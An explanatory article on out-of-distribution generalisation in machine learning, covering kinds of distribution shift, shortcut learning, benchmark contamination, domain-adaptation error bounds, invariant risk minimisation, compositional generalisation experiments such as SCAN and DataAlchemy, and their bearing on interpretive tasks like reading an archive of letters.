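# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning and its relevance to interpretive tasks

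## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of hand-written rules. Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to give right answers on inputs from a population other than the one its examples came from, such as scans from a new hospital or letters from a century that the examples barely cover. This ability is relevant to interpretive tasks, such as working out what a statute or a historical document means. People often ask for an interpretation because no earlier one quite fits. Whether these tasks are harder for models than sorting or translating, and whether unfamiliar material is the reason, depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar" means.

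### Fitting and testing

A developer begins with pairs, each made of an input $x$ (a photograph) and the right answer $y$ (the word "cat"). The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers inside it, sometimes many billions of them. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each answer is, and training adjusts the numbers so as to push down the average loss over the $n$ training pairs:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

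Nobody wants good answers on those $n$ pairs for their own sake, since the answers are already known. The aim is a low average over the whole population $p$ that the pairs came from:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), calls a model's average loss on its training data the empirical risk, and its expected loss over the entire population the data were drawn from the risk. Developers use the empirical risk to approximate the risk because they can't collect the entire population. The training distribution is that population, with the relative frequencies of everything in it.

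To find out whether a model has merely stored its examples, the developer sets aside a random portion of the data before training and measures the loss there. Because the split is random, these test pairs also come from $p$. They are in-distribution, and their average loss is a fair estimate of $R_p$ alone. If the model is then used on a population $q$, the relevant quantity is $R_q$, and a larger test set from $p$ does not help estimate it. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same, but from tomorrow the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The model passes every old test and fails every new case, and the change cannot be detected from the photographs. Any claim about $q$, including the error bounds that theorists have proved, therefore needs an assumption about how $q$ relates to $p$.

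The same chapter describes a real and more ordinary case. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even on randomly held-out samples. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits, so a high score would have been very little evidence that the test could tell whether a sixty-year-old man was ill.

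### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a difference between two joint distributions, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

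$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given input, stays the same. The textbook's example is a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

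Under label shift, the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates this with an outbreak of disease. In an invented example, 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people cough. If one person in a hundred is sick, about 7% of those who cough have the disease. If an outbreak raises that to one in ten and the coughing rates stay the same, the figure is 47%, so a model fitted before the outbreak will now classify far too many sick people as healthy. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) connects this pattern with problems in which the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

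Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the same patient with the same history can receive a different diagnosis. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a translation system fitted to one region's usage picks the wrong word in another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled by 2012. They thought cases where $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ both change were impossible to solve at the time.

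The boundaries between these types of shift are less clear than their names suggest. In the outbreak, $P(y \mid x)$ also changed, from 7% to 47%, although nobody redefined the disease. "Concept shift" is more useful as a name for cases where the meaning of the answer has changed. Usage also varies between authors. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count the arrival of a new category as concept shift, for instance when a model that knows only cats and dogs is shown a fox. On the narrower definition, the fox is a different problem, because the model has no category for it but no old answer has become wrong.

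### Unseen, unfamiliar, recent

An input can be new to a model without being out-of-distribution. Every item in an ordinary test set is unseen, and in a certain geometrical sense nearly every one lies outside the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, treat each input as a point in space and ask whether a new point falls within the convex hull of the training points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. When inputs have many dimensions, a new point almost never does. If the points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, it takes around $2^{d/2}/d$ samples before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull, or about eleven trillion for 100 dimensions. Real images behave similarly. Using only 30 of the 512 numbers by which a trained network represented each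 picture, Balestriero and colleagues found about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, inside the hull of the training images. Networks still classify such test images well, so falling outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will fail.

Material is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different population than the training data. Strictly, the term describes populations, but people also apply it to a single input that would have been very improbable in the training population. It is also a matter of degree. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, then gave it stories with errors in a rising share of the words. They used a second network to separate the model's internal activity into features and counted how many were active. The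 number grew almost in a straight line, to nearly 30% above normal when every word contained an error, with no obvious point at which the text became unfamiliar.

A text written after a model's training ended cannot have been in the training data, but it may still closely resemble that data. A football report written next week will be new to every model that exists today, yet similar to thousands of reports used in training. A parish clerk's note from 1690, written in dialect and full of private abbreviations, may resemble almost nothing in the training data, though it is three centuries older than the model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, accordingly treats shift over time as running towards either the future or the past.

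### Shortcuts

The blood test would have failed because it relied on a shortcut, a feature (here, being a student) that predicted the answer in the collected samples but does not predict it in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A random test set has the same arrangement, so all three rules pass it, and no amount of such testing can show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had been using position.

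Larger systems also learn shortcuts. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital very accurately, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and knowing how common pneumonia was at each hospital helped it predict the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues warn that collecting more data alone does not remove shortcuts, because many reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass. A shortcut does no visible harm until the population changes, so evidence about shortcuts has to come from out-of-distribution tests.

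### Large language models and contamination

All of this assumes that the training distribution can be described. For the X-ray classifier, it is a list of hospitals. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large text collections to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its developers seldom publish the text, and few people could survey it if they did. The 2022 review uses the category "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assume that their test differs from the training data but cannot check. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, regard the definition of shift for such models as an open problem, since a model may already have been trained on the test material or something close to it.

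*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad training covers more of the world, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar, but it also makes a model look robust whenever the test happens to resemble the training text. Suresh and colleagues got around this problem by training a small model on text whose contents were known. Another approach is to create new test material, which works until somebody posts it online and it ends up in a later model's training data.

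Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens: test files collected with the rest of the web, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, practice data modelled on a test, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations of test items also count, and they are harder to find.

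Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could measure the problem in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* because the developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of its initial training text and all of its later training data for "semantic duplicates", items with the same underlying logic as a test problem but different wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

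They then tested the effect of duplicates on MuSR, a reasoning test with none in the Olmo data they searched. They added rewritten versions of half its questions to the training data of three models, at four duplicates per question in 10,000 examples, which was their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than in models trained without any. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. In related experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar tests, but they did for MBPP, and Olmo scored near chance on the comparison test for MuSR. The evidence that scores are inflated is therefore good for these small models, but the evidence that the inflation reflects only narrow learning is weaker.

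Spiesberger and colleagues also raise an objection to their own project, which is that developers may not need to build models that cope with unfamiliar tasks if they can bring every common task into the training data. They grant that this may be enough for much practical use, but doubt that it amounts to the same ability. The objection is stronger for tasks that recur than for a question that comes up once.

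### Four tasks in one archive

Suppose a record office holds 3,000 letters in Danish from a family of timber merchants, written between 1790 and 1840 by two brothers, their sister and a clerk. An archivist might want four things from a model.

She may want to know who wrote an unsigned letter. This is pattern recognition, which assigns an input a category or value of a kind fixed in advance. She may want the letters sorted by subject without a list of subjects. This is clustering, which groups inputs by similarity without given categories. For visitors who read no Danish she needs translation, which renders a text in another language while keeping its meaning. Then a builder finds another letter behind a panel, in which the elder brother tells his sister that "the green door stays shut until Michaelmas". No other letter mentions a green door, and the sentence might concern a warehouse, a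 loan or a family quarrel. Working out what it implies is an interpretive task, one of saying what something means or how a rule applies, where the answer must rest on reasons and competent people may disagree.

Three questions bring out the differences.

| Task | Is the form of the answer fixed in advance? | Can the answer be checked? | Do existing examples settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hand | Yes, one of four names | Yes, against signed letters | Usually |
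| Group by subject | Only in that each letter gets a group | Only against some purpose | No; it depends on the choice of similarity |
| Translate | An English text, in any of many wordings | Largely, by a bilingual reader | For most sentences |
| Explain the phrase | No | By weighing reasons, unless another document turns up | No |

The rows overlap. A translator who reaches the phrase "the green door" has to decide whether to keep it literal, and that decision already involves a little interpretation. An interpretation is novel when existing examples do not settle it because the material, the context or the question is new. Some interpretations are not novel. If forty letters had used the phrase whenever a certain creditor was in town, it would be easy to interpret in the forty-first. Evidence on how much models' measured performance differs between the tasks comes later.

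A task can be interpretive or out-of-distribution without being both. If a model trained on clean pages has to identify which of four people wrote a box of damp-stained letters, the task is out-of-distribution, but it doesn't require arguing about meaning. The question of why Hamlet delays is interpretive, and readers still disagree about it, but the material is very familiar because an LLM's training text probably contains thousands of essays on it.

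The green door example has both properties. A check for strange inputs might well pass it, because its words are common and its grammar is plain. Within one family, though, the words stand for something different, which makes the case closer to concept shift than to a cartoon cat. If a model gets it wrong, the failure alone does not show whether the cause was the private usage or the need to build and defend an answer without a list of options. To separate the two, a tester has to vary one and hold the other constant, for example by asking the same kind of interpretive question about a famous letter and an obscure one.

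## What can be proved about performance on unfamiliar inputs

Any guarantee about a new population rests on an assumption about how it relates to the old one. Theorists have therefore asked which assumptions are enough, and how much error is possible when one of them fails. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) gave an answer in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and much later work builds on it. Their result applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In their terms, the source is the population that supplied the training data, and the target is the population on which people then use the model.

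### A ceiling on target error

Let $p$ be the source, $q$ the target, and $R_p(f)$ and $R_q(f)$ the shares of answers that a model $f$ gets wrong in each. The training procedure picks $f$ from some class of models, for instance all networks of one design. For every model in the class,

$$R_q(f) \;\le\; R_p(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p,q) + \lambda .$$

The term $R_p(f)$ is the source error, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

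The divergence $d(p,q)$ compares the source and target inputs. Any two models in the class give different answers on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. It does not depend on the correct answers, so researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. In practice, they train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and take the divergence to be small if the classifier does little better than guessing.

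The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_p(g) + R_q(g)$ over all models $g$ in the class. When it is large, no model in the class does well on both populations.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the model that reaches $\lambda$. In the target, $f$ can be wrong only where $g$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_q(f)$ is at most $R_q(g)$ plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(p,q)$ higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most $R_p(f) + R_p(g)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

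Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods, then used them to judge whether clothing reviews were positive. Classifiers made more errors when the estimated divergence between their training reviews and the clothing reviews was larger, as the bound suggests. But the bound was useless for predicting the error rate, because for books and DVDs the estimated divergence alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

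They had also left out a term. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs of each kind adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the ceiling, where $v$ measures the flexibility of the class and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Their simple classifiers, which weighed 1,600 words and word pairs, had $v = 1601$, and they had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With those figures the term comes to between 9 and 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. The bound is much better at showing what success depends on than at predicting how well a particular model will do.

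### When 40% of the right answers change

A hypothetical example shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose the source and target contain the same inputs in the same proportions, and each input has two possible answers, one of which is right. Between training and use, somebody revises the rule that determines the right answer, which reverses it for 40% of the inputs. The model's error rate under the old rule was 5%.

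The divergence is 0, because any two models disagree equally often in both populations. On a changed input, every model is wrong under exactly one of the two rules, so its error rates in the source and target add up to at least 40%. Therefore $\lambda$ is also at least 40%. It is exactly 40% if the class contains the old rule, which makes no errors in the source and has a 40% error rate in the target. The ceiling is then $5\% + 0\% + 40\% = 45\%$.

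The true error can be narrowed down further. Let $a$ be the share of all inputs that changed and that the model used to get wrong. With only two possible answers, the model now gets these right. It is wrong on the other changed inputs, and still wrong on the unchanged inputs that it got wrong before:

$$R_q(f) = (0.40 - a) + (0.05 - a) = 0.45 - 2a .$$

Since the model's initial error was 5%, $a$ is between 0 and 0.05, and the target error is between 35% and 45%. If the class contained no model that good, $\lambda$ and the ceiling would be higher, but the true error would stay in the same range.

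In a second hypothetical world, nobody revised the rule. The inputs are the same, in the same proportions, so any calculation on unlabelled inputs, however many it uses, has the same chance of giving a particular result in both worlds. Such a calculation cannot distinguish the two worlds, even though the model's error is 5% in one and at least 35% in the other. A few correct answers from the target would quickly distinguish them, since a person who checked twenty of the model's answers would expect to find one mistake if the error were 5% and at least seven if it were 35% or more.

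Ben-David and colleagues had the same difficulty with $\lambda$. Estimating it requires labelled examples from the target, and anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source model. For the reviews they treated $\lambda$ as negligible, which is reasonable when most words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. According to their bound, with classifiers of the same flexibility and a total distance of 0.715 between the populations, a developer with about 3,130 labelled target examples does best to ignore the source data, however much there is.

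### When the right answers stay the same

The example involved concept shift, so it is tempting to think that covariate shift, in which the right answer to any given input stays fixed, must be safe. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it is not. (Domain adaptation means using labelled source examples, often with unlabelled target inputs, to build a model for the target.)

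One proof uses closely spaced points along a line. The training data cover only the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always 0, and the target data contain only the even-numbered points. One possible rule gives 0 for the even-numbered points too, while another gives 1. Both rules fit all the data available to the learner. Whatever the learner predicts for the even-numbered points, its error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

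A small divergence does not rule out this failure. If the class contains only cut-off rules, which give one answer below some point on the line and the other above it, the divergence is close to zero because every stretch of line holds nearly equal shares of odd and even points. Every learner fails in the same way on a second construction in the same paper, which has a small $\lambda$ and a large divergence. The earlier bound shows that a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together sufficient for a guarantee, and assuming fixed answers then adds nothing to it.

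These results also apply to common remedies such as reweighting, which counts training examples more heavily when they resemble target inputs. Suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the training answer is 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The model must answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, and all target inputs are above 0.95. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.85, so the model answers 0 for every target input. Reweighting gives more weight to the training examples above 0.95, so the model answers 1 there instead. This cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the right answer for target inputs is still 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the right answer has changed to 0, and the learner has the same data in both cases.

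Another remedy is to train a network to represent inputs internally in a way that makes source and target look alike, which reduces the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that this can increase target error. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with answer 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with answer 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half. A model that answers 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both, so $\lambda$ is 0. If the network shifts the two groups so that they overlap exactly, the divergence falls to zero, but every position now has opposite right answers in the two populations. Source and target error then always add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ rises to 1 and any reduction in source error increases target error.

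Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment makes some error unavoidable whenever the answers occur in different proportions in the two populations. In their experiments with three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten rounds of alignment and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

These results all describe worst cases. The impossibility theorems assume an opponent who chooses the rule after seeing the learner's method, and real problems are often easier. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that adaptation clearly works in practice. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, and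 the number of labelled examples needed falls back to its usual level. Unlabelled inputs are therefore worth collecting when there is good reason from elsewhere to believe the assumptions, since the inputs cannot provide that reason.

### Models with equal scores

The bound is the same for every model in the class with the same source error, but their target errors can vary considerably below it. In the 40% example, two models that both scored 95% before the change could have target errors of 35% and 45%, and they could not be told apart using the old test or the unlabelled inputs.

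D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Nothing in the procedure favours a model that will also do well under a shift, so the model it returns depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its examples.

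Underspecification differs from the familiar kind of shortcut failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model on the training distribution would have to use it, and every well-trained copy should share the defect. With underspecification, an equally accurate model without the defect may exist, and copies trained by the same procedure fail in different ways.

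D'Amour and colleagues trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. They varied only choices that did not affect the models' ordinary test scores, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy between groups of people, some used data from a population different from the one used in training, and some altered one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed. In every application, stress-test results varied with these arbitrary choices.

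One trained copy's success or failure on unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of how other copies trained the same way will perform. There are some grounds for optimism, because making a model rely on the right features need not reduce its accuracy on familiar inputs.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among equally good models takes extra information, which differences within the training data may provide. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that developers usually shuffle together data from different places and times, which hides the regularities that vary between them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of being a cow. Their method keeps such sources separate as "environments" and looks for features that have the same relation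 to the answer in all of them.

They tested it on coloured digits, and *Fishr* (2021) gives the figures. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The designers flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that identified every digit correctly from its shape would score 75%. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in most training cases, and reversed the pattern in the test.

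| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training on equal amounts from both environments favours colour, at 85% against 75%. Invariant risk minimisation splits the model into a part $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a part $w$, which turns them into an answer. It then solves

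$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to } w \text{ being the best possible choice on top of } \Phi \text{ in every environment } e .$$

Suppose $\Phi$ extracts only colour. The best prediction for a green digit is "high with 90% confidence" in one environment and "high with 80% confidence" in the other, so no $w$ is best in both. If $\Phi$ extracts shape, 75% confidence is right in both, and the condition holds.

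Solving this exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. In each environment, they measure how quickly the loss would change if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down, and they add the square of that rate to the training loss. A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence would have a lower loss with more confidence in one environment and less in the other, so it is penalised in both.

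Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that the method can fail if there are too few environments. The coloured digits can illustrate this if each picture also has a border that matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, the reverse of colour. A rule could then use colour when the picture has an even number of dark pixels and the border when it has an odd number. If the pixel count is unrelated to everything else, this rule is right 85% of the time in both environments. It passes the invariance condition and is more accurate than using shape, but its accuracy will collapse if colour and border both reverse in the test. A third environment in which colour and border each matched the label only 70% of the time would show that the rule is not invariant. With many possible shortcuts, a developer may need many environments, and they have to differ in ways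 that expose those shortcuts.

The penalty version has further problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found failures on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits, dividing the training data into environments in two ways. The method did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a network given greyscale pictures solved the task perfectly, so the shapes contained the answer. Using variation between sources is a sound idea, but these results give little reason to expect the method to find the right feature without help.

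### New combinations of familiar parts

Some more recent theorems are more encouraging. They concern inputs in which the parts are familiar and only their combination is new. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines this as a case in which no combination in the test occurs in training. Its example is a small blue cube, shown to a model that has seen small things, blue things and cubes, but never all three at once.

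*Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves when such a case is solvable. It treats an input as generated by hidden variables, each depending on a few others, and requires that the values each variable depends on have appeared together in training, though different variables can rely on different training examples. If a cube's outline depends on size and shape and its surface on colour, then small red cubes cover the outline of a small blue cube and large blue balls cover its surface. If the way it reflected light depended on colour and shape together, the condition would fail, because no training example was both blue and a cube.

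*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules (2026)* has a similar theorem for reasoning in language models. It represents reasoning as layers of linked choices and assumes that every local link required for a new prompt already occurred under at least one training prompt.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) combines several specialised models derived from one base model $p_b$. It multiplies the base model's probability for each next word by the ratio $p_i/p_b$ for each specialised model $p_i$. The proof assumes that each specialised model differs from the base model only at its own positions in the text, and that these positions don't overlap. At any position, all but one of the ratios then equal 1, so the specialised model for that position determines the word. This assumption is plausible for filling separate boxes on a form, but much less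 so for an essay in which changing the first paragraph alters what the last one should claim.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) reports experiments on 200 artificial worlds in which the training facts left one law ambiguous. Networks that were given one fact resolving the ambiguity and trained for 2,000 more passes retrieved 77.4%, 100% and 100% of held-out combinations at three depths. Matched networks without that fact retrieved 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6%. Further training barely changed their accuracy, so, as with underspecification, it did not make up for information missing from the data.

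These premises are easy to check in an artificial world but hard to check for an LLM whose training text is unpublished. They also exclude some of the cases that matter most for interpretation, such as the merchants' green door. Theorems about recombining known links cover that case only if another letter supplies the missing link.

### Disputed answers

The error bounds above all measure mistakes against a right answer, which a contested interpretation may not have. The definitions of Ben-David and colleagues allow an answer to be uncertain, but *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) objects that their bounds cover only two categories and are practical only when every input has a fixed label.

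A simple calculation supports the first objection. Suppose competent readers split 60 to 40 between two readings of every passage, and a model's error is its chance of disagreeing with a randomly chosen reader. The best any model can do is side with the majority and be "wrong" 40% of the time. If source and target are identical, its target error is also 40%. But $\lambda$ is then $40\% + 40\% = 80\%$, which brings the ceiling to 120%, and this is uninformative because error can never exceed 100%. The 40% is also a poor measure of quality, since it depends only on how many readers disagree and not on whether the minority has the better argument.

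One way round this is to appoint a panel of experts and count its majority verdict as the right answer. The theorems then apply, but they bound the model's disagreement with that panel. If other experts later replace the members and read the same passages differently, the right answers change, and $\lambda$ can rise even though the texts are the same.

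## Experiments with models whose training data are fully known

Outsiders can rarely tell what is new to an LLM, so some researchers write a program that generates every training example and train a randomly initialised network on those examples. They then know exactly what is unfamiliar in a test, such as a five-letter string when no training string had five letters. They can also change one feature of the data, train again and see whether the result changes.

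These experiments are good for showing why a network fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an LLM would fail on legal or historical texts. The networks are usually small, and one trained only on letter strings has no other knowledge to draw on, whereas an LLM's training text may contain thousands of puzzles resembling a new one. In these tasks, a formula gives the one right answer to every question, and there is nothing that competent people would read differently.

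### New combinations of known words

An influential early experiment of this kind is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Networks had to turn simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), accuracy was almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but very poor when they required longer action sequences than any in training or used a word that had appeared in training only on its own. In one version of the test, the networks were trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in many constructions but on "jump" only as a bare command, and then had to combine "jump" with everything else. Lake and Baroni pointed out that a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

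Other researchers soon questioned the result or improved on it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better scores with an altered network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) found that a network trained on a changing stream of tasks that required combining known parts could do so about as systematically as people. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, similar training let a network handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Since networks can evidently generalise in this way, later experiments have looked for the features of data or design that cause it.

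### DataAlchemy

LLMs often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether it still works outside the training distribution. They built an artificial setting called DataAlchemy, in which every text is a string of two to six capital letters. The two main operations are "rotate" and "shift". Rotate moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical query gives a string and two operations, and the network has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. For APPL with rotate and then shift, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

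Zhao and colleagues first changed the operations. The table gives an example of each condition and the share of outputs in which both the intermediate step and the answer were exactly right.

| Condition | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
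| One new operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The errors followed the training data closely. A network trained only on rotate–shift was given the string HUSP and told to rotate it twice. It correctly produced UHFC, but then shifted this to HFCU, as in all its training examples, instead of rotating it back to HUSP. In another test, networks trained on rotate–shift had to shift first and then rotate. They got every intermediate step wrong but every final answer right, because these two operations give the same result in either order. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, so that order mattered, networks trained on shift–reverse got every step and every answer wrong on reverse–shift.

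Failure on a wholly new operation is less informative than failure on a new combination. Nothing in the training data indicates what a new operation's symbol does, so a person with the same examples would fail too. For new combinations, the network scored 0.01% even though it had practised both operations. But the training data were also consistent with a wrong rule. In the table's example, every training query that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so the data fit both "after a shift, always rotate" and "follow the second instruction". This is a small case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and with only two operations there was little variety to prevent it.

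The next experiments varied string length. Networks trained on four-letter strings were right every time on new four-letter strings and never on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Their outputs tended to keep the length used in training. For one five-letter string, the network wrote TYYV instead of TYYDV. Under exact-match scoring, this near miss counts as a complete failure. The full outputs for five-letter strings scored 0.18 on a measure of edit distance where 0 is perfect. Padding the training strings to a fixed maximum length did not help, but packing the training text to expose the network to a range of lengths did. Networks also did well on the numbers of operations in their training data and failed on others.

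*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, by rewarding correct final answers. Every training example needed at most four steps, but the transformer also solved examples from test sets that went up to eleven. Its training examples varied in length, unlike the four-letter strings in DataAlchemy. The task and training method also differed, so the comparison does not show whether the varied lengths caused the success.

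The third kind of change was to the format. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced between 5% and 30% of the symbols in a query. Accuracy fell steadily as this proportion rose, and insertions did the most harm. Some of the drop may be unrelated to generalisation, since deleting or replacing a letter removes information needed for the original answer.

The networks recovered quickly when they received a few examples of the new operations. A share of 0.015% was enough (for scale, 0.015% of all 456,976 four-letter strings is about 69). Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. A more favourable reading is that the network must have learned something general, probably by reusing what it already had, because so few examples cannot contain the answers for most strings. But when the letters were in unfamiliar arrangements, extra examples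 helped with test strings close to the training strings and hardly at all with strings three edits away.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They also fine-tuned (trained further) two existing LLMs on DataAlchemy examples. LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of new combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both scored almost zero on problems with one or three steps. The fine-tuning used 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million very similar examples. The results therefore apply to heavily specialised LLMs, and the same LLMs might do better if someone explained the puzzle in a prompt instead.

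The proposed explanation is that success depends on the distance between the training and test distributions, rather than on a network's design or size. It comes with an error bound much like those in the previous section:

$$R_q(f) \le R_{\text{emp}}(f) + 2B\,\Delta(p,q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is again the chance of failure, and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event, which ranges from 0 to 1. If no test query could have occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, although the loss cannot exceed $B$. The same is true for strings of five letters and of six, and would be true for a network that passed every test, so the bound is valid but cannot explain why these networks failed.

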